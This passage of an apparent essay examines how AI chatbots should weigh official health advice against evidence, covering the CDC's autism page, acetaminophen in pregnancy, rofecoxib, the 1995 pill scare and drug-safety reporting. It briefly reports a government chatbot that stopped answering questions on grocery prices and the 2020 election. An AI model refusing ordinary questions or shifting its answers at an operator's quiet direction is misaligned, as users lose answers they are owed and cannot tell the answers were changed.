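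The CDC's new text has one fair point. "Infant vaccines" covers more than MMR, which children receive after their first birthday, and researchers have studied the others less. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to decide whether the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism. Later studies partly filled the gap. In 2013 Frank DeStefano and colleagues compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and found no difference in the total amount of immune-stimulating material they had received from vaccines by age two. In 2025 Danish researchers studied aluminium, an ingredient of many infant vaccines, in 1.2 million children. For each extra milligram of aluminium, the rate of neurodevelopmental disorders, which include autism, was 7% lower (95% confidence interval 3% to 10% lower). This result is hard to reconcile with meaningful harm, though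 aluminium probably doesn't protect children either.

Studies can only set an upper limit on how large a harm could be, so by the standard on the CDC's page, no claim that a medicine does not cause a disease could be evidence-based. A model can instead say that large studies have found no link, and that the upper limit on any harm is very low for MMR and somewhat higher for the other vaccines.

The CDC's change of position should barely lower a model's confidence, because a politician would probably have ordered it whatever the evidence. Suppose an agency working normally would announce a suspected harm 80% of the time if the harm is real and 5% of the time if it is not. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 16 and would raise a 5% probability of harm to 46%. Now suppose there is an even chance that a politician would have ordered the announcement regardless of the evidence. The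 chance of an announcement becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%, if the harm is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%, if it is not. The ratio drops to 1.7, and the announcement raises the probability of harm from 5% to only 8%. If the politician was certain to order it, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. By Kennedy's own account, the CDC page is close to this last case.

Critics of vaccines use the same reasoning against the old page, which they say drug companies had shaped. A model should check both versions in the same way, such as by looking at whether the agency published a review of the evidence, whether its own scientists carried out that review, and whether regulators in countries with different politics agree. Health authorities abroad and the large studies support the old position, not the new one.

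### Acetaminophen in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol, the best-known US brand of acetaminophen (called paracetamol in many countries), and linked it to autism. The same day, the FDA began changing the label to say that use in pregnancy may be associated with autism and with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). But its commissioner wrote in a letter to doctors that no causal link had been established and that some studies contradicted one. He also called acetaminophen the safest over-the-counter option for pain and fever in pregnancy. The letter was much closer to the evidence than Trump's advice.

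Regulators elsewhere did not follow. Britain's medicines agency said there was no evidence that the drug causes autism. The European Medicines Agency said no new evidence required it to change its advice, which was already to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. The main US association of obstetricians kept recommending the drug. Kennedy was still talking about the drug in August 2026, when *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) included his account of the science on acetaminophen among several false, misleading or baseless claims.

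The suspicion did come from real research. Yuelong Ji and colleagues measured acetaminophen in the umbilical cord blood of 996 babies in Boston. The odds of a later autism diagnosis were 3.6 times as high in the third of babies with the highest levels as in the third with the lowest (95% confidence interval 1.62–8.60). But the body clears the drug within hours, so cord blood mainly reflects what the mother took around the birth. In August 2025 Diddier Prada and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of acetaminophen and child development, and 27 of them reported a link. A coauthor, Andrea Baccarelli, had been a paid expert for families suing the drug's makers. A larger problem is that counting positive studies can't remove a bias that most of them share.

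The most likely bias is confounding. Women take acetaminophen for fever, infection, migraine and pain, and these conditions, or the genes behind some of them, may be related to autism. Comparing siblings removes much of this confounding, because if a woman took the drug in one pregnancy and not in another, her two children still share many of their genes and usually grow up in the same home.

Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues made this comparison in Sweden, in a 2024 study of 2,480,797 children. Of the children whose mothers had used acetaminophen, 1.53% had an autism diagnosis by age ten, against 1.33% of the others. After they adjusted for other differences, the rate was 5% higher in the exposed children (hazard ratio 1.05, 1.02–1.08). When they compared siblings, the difference disappeared (0.98, 0.93–1.04).

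The Swedish study's weak point is its record of who took the drug. It relied on midwives' interviews and prescriptions, which recorded use in only 7.5% of pregnancies, whereas about half of pregnant women in other studies report taking it. If half of the Swedish women took it, about 46% of the children counted as unexposed were in fact exposed. A true increase of 20% would then look like one of about 10%. The upper end of the sibling result, 4%, would correspond to a true increase of about 8%, or one extra case per 1,000 children. Comparing siblings can make this kind of error worse, so the real limit may be somewhat higher. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with an increase close to the Boston figure.

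Francesco D'Antonio and colleagues combined the sibling studies in January 2026 and got almost the same result (odds ratio 0.98, 0.93–1.03). This adds little independent support because Swedish children make up most of the total. However, an earlier Norwegian study of 2,919 sibling pairs found that children whose mothers took acetaminophen for more than 28 days had somewhat poorer movement, communication and behaviour at age three than their siblings. That study did not measure autism diagnoses.

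There is probably less than a 10% chance that occasional use of acetaminophen during pregnancy raises the child's risk of autism by a tenth or more. Weeks of daily use are less well studied, so it is reasonable to be less certain about their effects. The evidence makes it defensible for a label to say the drug "may be associated" with autism, but not to tell women to avoid it, especially since ibuprofen, the obvious substitute, can harm the baby's kidneys in the second half of pregnancy.

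### The childhood vaccine schedule

A vaccine schedule is a recommendation, so it depends on values and local conditions as well as facts. Britain began routinely vaccinating children against chickenpox in January 2026, three decades after the United States, though neither country had misread the studies. A government can therefore shorten its schedule without making a false claim about safety.

In January 2026 the CDC, citing Denmark's shorter schedule, recommended vaccinating every child against 11 diseases, down from 17. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept its own longer list. *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (Stein, 2026) reports that the courts then blocked the administration from changing the schedule. On 10 August Trump signed an executive order in another attempt to change it. The order calls for fewer recommended vaccines and puts pressure on states to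 loosen their requirements, according to *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026). *Trump signs executive order to change childhood vaccine schedule* (Stoddart and Chang, 2026) explains that the order was unlikely to affect families' access to vaccines immediately.

The order also calls for splitting MMR into three separate shots, and the headline of CBS News' *Trump signs order on childhood vaccination recommendations, citing autism* (2026) gives autism as the reason. This part does depend on a factual claim, that MMR causes autism, which is false. Andrew Wakefield made the same proposal at the 1998 press conference that started the MMR scare. Separate shots would leave children unprotected for longer between injections, and Merck stopped making them for the US market in 2009.

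In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, which Kennedy runs, announced measures to improve vaccine injury research, reporting and patient care (HHS (2026)). Better surveillance is worth having whatever the motive, since surveillance is how officials caught the harm from RotaShield. But a campaign that encourages reporting will increase the number of reports even if vaccines are no more dangerous. If reports rise in 2027, a model should allow for this before treating the rise as a safety signal.

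### Kennedy's case for AI and a government chatbot

Kennedy has argued that AI will free patients from having to defer to experts at all. *RFK Jr. Wants You to See A Chatbot Not Your Doctor* (2026), a critical commentary from Defend Public Health, quotes his remarks at a summit of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement on 29 September 2026. He said that a patient's record may run to a thousand pages while a doctor has six minutes, and that AI can read the whole record and give "a second opinion that is much better informed than any doctor". He also said that officials who say "trust the experts" would lose their power, because people could check the advice themselves. His example was a vaccine that officials say will prevent infection and transmission, when AI "may say it actually doesn't do that".

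The point about time is good, and the example is partly right. COVID-19 vaccines reduced infection and transmission for a while but did not prevent them, and some US officials overstated this protection in 2021. A well-calibrated model would correct that overstatement and also tell Kennedy that vaccines do not cause autism.

Doctors who replied to Kennedy focused on this second part. *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) quotes the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel as saying that AI draws on the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, also expects AI to strengthen mainstream recommendations. They are probably right about most questions, but medical literature and official advice are not the same. In 2001, a model drawing on the literature could have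 found good reasons to doubt rofecoxib's official label. Kennedy's spokesperson described the more modest aim of helping people compare their health data with the evidence and decide with their doctors.

The claim that AI beats any doctor goes beyond the research. Perrone notes that most of the studies in which AI outperformed doctors gave it detailed written cases. Real patients often leave out facts the model needs, and chatbots often give them a mix of good and bad advice.

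On the day of Kennedy's speech, the White House launched a chatbot built on nearly the opposite principle. America.gov takes every answer from official government websites and links to them, so users can check what officials said but not whether it was right. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that a White House design team built the chatbot, the General Services Administration runs it, and it uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

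This limit matters less when official sources contradict a politician. Trump had said in August that the United States required "72 jabs" for children. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot answered that it did not, and explained that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. The chatbot could give this answer because the CDC's older guidance was still available to cite. On acetaminophen, a similar chatbot could do well by citing the FDA's letter to doctors instead of the president.

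Autism is a harder case because the misleading claim is on the CDC's own website. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and epidemiologist, put 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects to the chatbot when it launched. She reports both right and wrong answers, and points out that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs. A test this small can reveal errors but can't show that they are rare, because even 37 correct answers would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 8%, by the rule of three.

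The chatbot's answers also changed quickly. Legum found that it answered a question about grocery prices on the first morning, refused it that afternoon and answered such questions again by evening. On the 2020 election, it first said that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later it declined to discuss past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Legum calls this censorship. That may be true of the election answers, but Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers while others got refusals, so ordinary variation between replies could explain some of the changes. Whatever the cause, an operator that controls a chatbot's sources and settings can change its health answers overnight, and users would not easily notice.

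### What developers tell their models

The companies that build language models have written different rules on this question, and Anthropic's are the most explicit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that the company's model, Claude, should hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

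That aim is right, but it doesn't specify how much weight an official position should get as evidence. A model that overrates its own reading of three abstracts could take the rule as permission to contradict a regulator that has read the full trial data. Another part of the constitution offers a partial safeguard. Because Claude talks to so many people, Askell and colleagues want it to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people weigh evidence for themselves.

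Under the objectivity rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but in August 2001 most doctors still accepted rofecoxib as safe for the heart even though trial data had made that doubtful. The rule would work better if it gave evidence priority when the two conflict.

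Under Google's policy guidelines, the Gemini app should avoid harmful medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus or with evidence-based practice. This rule protects well against an agency that breaks with the consensus, as the CDC did. It helps less with a new safety critique, because a consensus that a drug is safe may rest on trials too small to have found the harm.

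Who can override the rules also matters, since a government can be a customer. Anthropic lets operators (the businesses and agencies that build products on Claude) restrict its topics or have it decline questions, but does not let them instruct it to give false information that could endanger health. OpenAI lets developers override many of the Model Spec's defaults, but not its highest-level rules. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

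### Three policies of deference

A model could follow the competent authority (the body legally responsible for the question), follow the balance of evidence, or report the disagreement and the reasons for it. The table applies each policy to an agency that was right, one that was late and one that was wrong.

| Policy | Right: US advice on ivermectin, January 2021 | Late: the FDA's rofecoxib label, August 2001 | Wrong: the CDC's autism page, November 2025 |
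| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the authority | Wait for larger trials | No mention of the heart attacks in VIGOR | A link is still possible and unexamined |
| Follow the evidence | Perhaps a 17% chance that it saves lives, so wait for larger trials | About 80% likely that high doses cause heart attacks | Large studies have found no link |
| Report the disagreement | Early trials look good but are small and poorly controlled | Critics blame rofecoxib, Merck credits naproxen | The CDC changed its page, and medical bodies reject the change |

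Following the authority looks worst in the table only because the agency failed in two of the three cases, which is unusual. Suppose an agency is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a model reading the studies for itself is right on 85%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 18.5% of questions, and the agency will be right in 77% of those disagreements, so a model that always deferred would do better than one that always trusted its own reading. Agencies also see unpublished data and answer for their mistakes, and a persuasive user can't change their position mid-conversation.

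The argument for deference reverses when politics determines an agency's position. If the agency is right on only 60% of contested questions, the model is right in 79% of the disagreements. So the case for deference depends on how reliable the agency is on the particular subject, and that can change within months. For example, the FDA may still be reliable on liver damage from a new antibiotic while the CDC's website is unreliable on autism.

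This policy also has to define who counts as the authority. In September 2026, a parent asking about the vaccine schedule could have found different answers in the executive order and the schedule the courts had left in force, and got others from their state and the American Academy of Pediatrics. In South Africa in 2000, the government and the World Health Organization disagreed about whether to treat AIDS patients with effective drugs.

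Following the evidence does best in the table, though hindsight makes it look better than it is. The 17% and 80% come from careful readings with well-chosen starting probabilities, and a model answering quickly may not read as carefully or choose its starting probabilities as well. Its errors are also unlikely to be independent of the agency's, because it was trained partly on official documents. If those documents left out a harm, the model may leave it out too and treat its agreement with the agency as confirmation.

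The best argument for reporting the disagreement is that it can help people even when the model is wrong about who is right. A patient on rofecoxib who heard both explanations in 2001 could have asked for an older painkiller before anyone settled which was correct. Reporting the disagreement also prepares people for what they will find on the CDC's page. But if the model does nothing more, every dispute looks even, and a parent who hears one sentence from the CDC and one from its critics will think the science is divided.

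The policies work best together. A model should form its view from the evidence and count the agency's position as part of that evidence. The position deserves a lot of weight when the agency has data that outsiders lack and has published its reasoning, and little when a politician ordered it. The model should mention the disagreement when the person is likely to encounter it or could act on it, and say which side has the better evidence. When someone asks what an agency recommends, the accurate answer is the current recommendation, with its date, even if the model thinks the recommendation is poor.

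Comparing the date of an official statement with the dates of the evidence also helps to distinguish an agency that hasn't caught up from one that is wrong. In August 2001 the rofecoxib label predated the public analysis of VIGOR and so could not reflect it, which would have given a model good reason to go beyond the label. The CDC, however, rewrote its autism page after the large studies had appeared. In that case a model should look for new evidence that prompted the change and, if there is none, keep its earlier answer.

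## The costs of each error and the choice of reply

A chatbot should base its advice on the harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on probability. A 20% chance that a drug damages the liver is a good reason for a blood test, but usually a poor reason to give up a drug that prevents strokes.

### The threshold for acting on a warning

Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true. Someone who acts on a false warning pays the cost of a false alarm, *F*. Someone who ignores a true one pays the cost of a missed warning, *M*. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* and ignoring the warning costs *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

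*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. It is 10% if a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a false alarm (*F*:*M* = 1:9), and 90% if the reverse is true (9:1).

People who stop a useful drug lose its benefit even if the danger is real, so *M* is the harm that stopping would have prevented, minus that lost benefit.

Suppose that the new drug with the cluster of liver failures, if it is to blame, causes liver failure in 10 of every 100,000 patients a year. If it is a hay fever tablet with a close substitute, giving it up might be about as bad as a 1 in 100,000 risk of liver failure. *F* is then 1 and *M* is 10 − 1 = 9, so the threshold for stopping is 10%. If it is an arthritis drug that lets someone keep working, giving it up might be as bad as a 9 in 100,000 risk, which makes *F* 9, *M* 1 and the threshold 90%. Suppose instead that the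 drug prevents a stroke in 1 patient in 200 each year, and that a stroke is as bad as liver failure. Stopping the drug would then cause 50 strokes for every liver failure prevented. *M* is negative in this case, so even certainty that the drug causes liver failure would not justify stopping it without a replacement.

| Advice | Assumed *F*:*M* | Threshold | When the liver-failure example reaches it |
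| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention the suspicion and the symptoms to watch for | 1:19 | 5% | With only an online post, just about |
| Ask the doctor about a liver test | 1:4 | 20% | With the cluster of reports |
| Stop the hay fever tablet | 1:9 | 10% | With the cluster of reports |
| Stop the arthritis drug | 9:1 | 90% | Never |
| Stop the stroke drug without a replacement | *M* is negative | None | Never |

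The example's estimates for a harm this rare range from 30% to 84%, so all are between 20% and 90%. A model can therefore suggest a liver test and advise against giving up the arthritis drug without working out which estimate is right.

Regulators can use the same reasoning. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators might accept weaker proof when a drug may have killed someone, so that they investigate such cases first. A death makes *M* larger, which lowers the threshold.

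Mentioning a suspected side effect carries a small risk. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026), which describes a chatbot for questions about psychiatric drugs, warns that unsupported claims about side effects could lead people to stop treatment or could amplify nocebo responses, symptoms that arise because a person expects them. The risk grows as more suspicions are listed. If a drug has 40 suspected side effects and each has a 5% chance of being real, about two are real and the reader can't tell which. At such low probabilities, a model should mention only serious harms with early symptoms that a patient could recognise.

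The ratios in the table are assumptions, and patients would choose different ones. Someone who has already tried five arthritis drugs without success has more to lose by giving up the sixth. Before it says anything about stopping a drug, a model should therefore ask what the drug is for and what else the person has tried.

### The 1995 pill scare

On 19 October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills, which contain desogestrel or gestodene, doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein compared with older pills. The committee sent out 190,000 letters and told the media, according to Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer in *Risk Communication*. About 1.5 million women were taking the seven brands affected. The Independent reported that many doctors' surgeries received a large number of calls before anyone had told them about the warning. An official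 statement in the newspaper's *Anatomy of a Pill scare* urged women to carry on with their current course and see a doctor before it ended.

Many women stopped taking the pill anyway. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer put the increase at 3 to 6 clots per 20,000 women, which is less alarming than "twice the risk" sounds. In pregnancy, the figure is 12 per 20,000.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. One abortion provider counted 800 extra abortions in the first months, and a 1996 analysis in The Independent estimated 3,000 across the UK. Laurance (1997), in *Health*, reported an Office for National Statistics study that found 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer give 26,000 extra conceptions and 13,600 extra abortions. They put the cost of the extra abortions at £46 million, whereas Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, gives £4–6 million.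 The £46 million is probably "£4–6 million" with the dash missing, because it implies about £3,400 per abortion, compared with £300 to £460 for the lower figure.

*Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) provides the best evidence that the warning caused the rise. It compares conceptions before and after October 1995 and subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier to remove the usual seasonal pattern. Over five months, conceptions rose by 7.4% (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 10.7%) and abortions by 9.5%. The same comparison for 1996 and 1997, when there was no warning, showed no significant change. The effect was largest among young women. Abortions rose by 12.7% among teenagers, while conceptions among women aged 36 or over hardly changed. Births rose most in the poorest areas.

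Prescribing records seem to show otherwise. Martin, Hilton and Kerry (1997), in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, studied 100 general practices and found that the proportion of women on any pill had fallen by only 3.5% after six months. Women already on the pill were no more likely to have stopped taking it than in the year before. Most of the change came from women switching pills, and the share of users on third-generation pills fell from 53% to 18%.

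The two results are compatible. If about three million women took the pill, a 3.5% fall is roughly 100,000 women, and 30,000 extra conceptions would mean that three in ten of them became pregnant. That is high but possible, and other women could also have become pregnant. Someone who stopped in October and collected a new brand in January would count as a continuing user. Martin and colleagues also warn that a pill can fail if a woman switches brands incorrectly. Some teenagers may never have started.

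Later studies confirmed that third-generation pills carry a higher risk of clots than older pills, although people often describe the scare as a false alarm, and Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the risk. Hollander, in *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link*, describes a large British study that confirmed the risk and found fewer clots among pill users after the scare than the researchers would have expected if women had not switched pills. A European review reached the same conclusion about the risk. *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), from the British regulator, puts the yearly number of clots at 9 to 12 per 10,000 women on third-generation pills and 5 to 7 per 10,000 on older ones.

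The switch probably prevented more clots than the extra pregnancies caused. A million women changing to older pills would have avoided about 150 clots a year on the 1995 figures and 450 on the 2014 figures, while about 28,000 extra pregnancies would have caused fewer than 20 clots. The main harm was the unwanted pregnancies, some of which a different message would have prevented. Switching to an older pill had a small *F*, so moderate evidence was enough to recommend it, but stopping without another contraceptive had a large *F*. Women who saw a headline giving only the relative risk had to choose between the two on their own.

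It happened again in France in 2012, over the same risk. *A rise in births following contraceptive failure in France* describes a substantial drop in pill use and reports that most women who stopped taking the pill switched to condoms or other less reliable methods.

### What silence costs

Officials can also withhold a warning because they fear causing a scare. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes how Isabel Gal, a doctor studying spina bifida in 1965, came to suspect hormone pregnancy tests, which were pills that doctors gave women to find out whether they were pregnant. William Inman, a government drug-safety doctor, privately agreed that the tests were "not essential", since harmless alternatives existed. But the tests contained hormones similar to those in the contraceptive pill. Inman feared that publicity would frighten women into giving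 up the pill, and he recalled being "advised not to discuss these possibilities".

Primodos, the best-known of these tests, stayed on sale in Britain until 1978. Whether it harmed babies is still disputed. An official expert group found in 2017 that the evidence did not support a causal link, while a government-commissioned review concluded in 2020 that regulators should have acted in 1967. Regulators could have acted without settling the question. Women would have lost almost nothing by giving up the tests, so even a small probability of harm was enough to justify acting. Inman's worry about the pill was reasonable, but officials could have addressed it by telling doctors to use urine tests and women to keep taking their contraceptives.

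Most warnings are missed because nobody reports the side effect. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies that had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. Even striking illnesses go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of the 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme.

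Because side effects are under-reported, even a small cluster of reports is worth taking seriously. But estimates of under-reporting can't be used to calculate a death toll, as critics of vaccines sometimes try to do by multiplying the number of reported deaths by ten or more. Many reports describe coincidences, which this method multiplies along with any real side effects. The reporting rate also differs between drugs, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* calls the true extent of under-reporting unknown.

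Patients have their own reasons for not reporting side effects. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In ten of them, patients did not recognise a side effect or did not know they could report it. In six, some believed that only safe drugs reach the market, or that doctors already know about the serious side effects. Others said a doctor had played down the reaction. A chatbot that replies "this drug is safe and well studied" reinforces both of those beliefs.

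Companies have also withheld reports. Onakpoya and colleagues describe dithiazanine iodide, a deworming drug that killed eight people. Journals reported two of the deaths, and the other six appeared only in a company brochure.

Vague reassurance can also damage trust. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. These were survey answers about a hypothetical vaccine, so the effect on behaviour may differ, but the result undermines the usual argument that vague reassurance persuades people.

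### Social media rules on medical claims

During the pandemic, YouTube and Facebook tried to limit false alarms by removing them. In May 2020 YouTube banned claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the World Health Organization or local health authorities. In September 2021 it extended its vaccine rules to all approved vaccines and banned claims that they cause chronic side effects, apart from rare ones that health authorities recognised. YouTube still allowed personal accounts and discussion of vaccine trials, but the exception for recognised side effects didn't cover claims about new ones.

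Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. In February 2021 it also banned the claim that the virus was man-made, then allowed it again in May. Its parent company, Meta, said it had removed 27 million posts from Facebook and Instagram by July 2022 and restored 1.3 million after appeals. About 5% of the removals were therefore mistakes by Meta's own rules, and the true share is probably higher, since many people never appeal.

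Facebook put a warning label on posts that shared an investigation by the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The article, published on 2 November 2021, was about Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in Pfizer's vaccine trial. Brook Jackson, a former regional director at Ventavia, alleged that the company had falsified data, revealed to staff which participants had received the vaccine, and followed up side effects slowly. Lead Stories, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, judged that the article lacked context. The *BMJ*'s editors complained to Mark Zuckerberg that the fact-check was "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" and had identified no factual error.

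The editors were right about the article, but Lead Stories was also right that many people read too much into it. Ventavia had enrolled about 1,000 of the trial's 44,000 participants. The main result rested on 170 cases of COVID-19, eight of them in the vaccine group, and about four of the 170 would have come from Ventavia's sites. Even if staff had recorded all four as placebo cases when they belonged in the vaccine group, the vaccine's efficacy would fall only from 95% to about 92%. A note with that calculation would have helped readers more than a label suggesting that the article was unreliable.

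The companies later dropped most of these rules. Meta stopped removing COVID-19 misinformation in June 2023 in countries where the health emergency had ended, and in January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. YouTube retired its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024 and in 2025 offered banned creators a chance to return. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the Biden administration had been wrong to press Facebook to remove posts, but neither his statement nor the rule changes are evidence that the removed claims were true.

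No well-documented case shows that the platforms' rules delayed the discovery of a real side effect, though some people say they did. Brianne Dressen, who became ill after receiving AstraZeneca's vaccine in a trial, joined a 2023 lawsuit alleging that government pressure had led platforms to censor support groups for people who believed a vaccine had injured them. Losing such a group harms its members. But to show that the loss delayed a discovery, someone would have to identify a side effect, find removed posts that described it early, and show that doctors and regulators did not already have the same information. Doctors in Europe identified the rare clots caused by AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021, within weeks of the first cases, and Israeli and American doctors linked the mRNA vaccines to heart inflammation that spring. Both findings came through hospitals and official reporting while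 the platforms' rules were in force.

Changes in menstrual periods after vaccination came to light partly through social media. In February 2021 the anthropologist Kate Clancy described on Twitter an unusually heavy period after her vaccination, and many others replied with similar experiences. Clancy and Katharine Lee then surveyed more than 39,000 people. The European Medicines Agency recommended adding heavy menstrual bleeding to the product information in October 2022. The 20-month delay arose because researchers had not asked about periods in the vaccine trials, not because of censorship. But a stricter filter on social media could have removed these early reports.

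The benefits of removal are doubtful as well. David Broniatowski and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook's policy removed some anti-vaccine pages but did not reduce overall engagement with anti-vaccine content. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2024) estimated that posts flagged as false did far less to discourage vaccination than unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines, because far more people saw the unflagged ones. The most viewed of these was an accurate newspaper headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. A rule against false statements doesn't cover such a headline, which is true but misleads by leaving out how often healthy people die in any two-week period.

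### When one model answers millions

A chatbot can repeat the same mistake to far more patients than one doctor can. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a new side effect. About 100 will dismiss it, and the other 900 can still report cases. Now suppose all their patients instead ask one model, which has a 10% chance of making the same error with everyone. The average number of patients misled is unchanged, but there is now a 10% chance that all of them are misled and nobody is left to notice the side effect.

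Real cases are less extreme. Chatbots vary their answers, and doctors also make correlated errors because they read the same labels and journals. But *The Parallel Consultation* cites a 2025 estimate that 40 million people already use ChatGPT for health advice. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so asking a second one may add little independent checking.

Dismissing a symptom can harm the person who asked and also delay the discovery of a drug's side effects. Suppose a regulator investigates a drug after three reports of an unusual illness, and people report 6% of cases. The third report will arrive after about 50 cases. If chatbots dissuade a third of the people who would have reported, the reporting rate falls to 4% and the third report arrives after about 75 cases. The regulator would see fewer reports and could take that as a sign that the drug is safe.

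A model that encourages suspicion creates the opposite problem. If it tells everyone with joint pain that their new drug may be responsible, the regulator could receive hundreds of reports prompted by one chatbot. A model can reduce this risk by asking what happened, and when, before it suggests a drug as the cause. Whoever files the report should also note that the person consulted a chatbot, so that reviewers can allow for its influence.

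A model needs much less evidence to encourage a patient to report a reaction than to suggest changing treatment. A report takes the patient a few minutes and gives the regulator a little more work, while a missing report can lead to harm for people who have not yet taken the drug. Regulators ask for suspected reactions, so nobody has to prove first that the drug caused them. The model should encourage reports only of serious or unexpected reactions, since large numbers of reports about known mild ones are not useful.

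### Side effects in searches and conversations

People search online for symptoms they never mention to a doctor, and researchers have used these searches to look for side effects. One study followed searches for the antidepressant paroxetine and the cholesterol drug pravastatin, which together can raise blood sugar. Over 12 months, about 10% of people who searched for both drugs also searched for related terms such as "blurry vision", compared with 5% for paroxetine and 4% for pravastatin, according to Pharmacy Times' *Web search data can help reveal adverse drug interactions*. People who search for a drug may not be taking it, and those who look up two drugs may be sicker than those who look up one, so the difference is at most a signal.

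In *Toward Enhanced Pharmacovigilance Using Patient-Generated Data on the Internet*, White, Harpaz and colleagues analyzed queries from 80 million consenting users. Search logs performed about as well as spontaneous reports on a standard list of known side effects, and added information to them. But people may search for a known side effect because they have read about it. In *Early identification of adverse drug reactions from search log data*, White, Wang and colleagues (2016) therefore used only searches from before each side effect became public, and could still detect new ones.

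Conversations with chatbots should contain better evidence than searches do, because people often give the dose, the timing and their other illnesses. At present, little of this evidence reaches regulators. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that usage data and feedback go to the companies, which treat them as commercial secrets. Reiter wants governments to make companies report safety problems with their chatbots and to make reporting easy for users. The same channel could carry reports of suspected drug side effects, but only with users' consent, since people who expect a company to forward their conversations may stop describing their symptoms.

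Models are not ready to judge such cases alone. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, found their outputs too inconsistent for unsupervised use. In one comparison, ChatGPT answered drug-counselling questions well but was much worse than pharmacists at recognising complex reactions. It is safer for a chatbot to help the patient write the report and leave the question of cause to the regulator's staff.

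A model should look up the current form for reporting side effects before directing anyone to it. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026) states that in March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace seven older databases, so a model relying on its training could send people to the wrong place.

### Four replies

A useful reply includes the evidence, how far to trust it, and what would change the answer. It also includes a next step that is safe even if the answer is wrong, and explains how to report a side effect. The four replies below follow this pattern.

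In August 2001, a person with arthritis who takes 25 mg of rofecoxib a day asks whether the drug causes heart attacks. Older painkillers work just as well, so relatively weak evidence of harm is enough to justify switching.

> Rofecoxib may well raise the risk of a heart attack. In a large trial, 20 of about 4,000 people taking 50 mg a day had one, compared with 4 of about 4,000 taking naproxen. The manufacturer says naproxen protected the second group, but to explain the difference, it would have to protect the heart much better than aspirin does. I think there is roughly an 80% chance that 50 mg a day is dangerous, and perhaps 60% for your dose, which that trial did not test. A large trial against placebo could settle the question. I suggest asking your doctor this week about an older painkiller, especially if you have heart disease, and mentioning any past ulcer, because the older drugs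 are harder on the stomach. It's important to keep taking any aspirin your doctor has prescribed for your heart, and to call an ambulance if you have chest pain. If you have had heart trouble on rofecoxib, you or your doctor can report it to the FDA's MedWatch programme.

In December 2026, a parent of a one-year-old in the United States has read the CDC's page and asks whether the MMR vaccine can cause autism.

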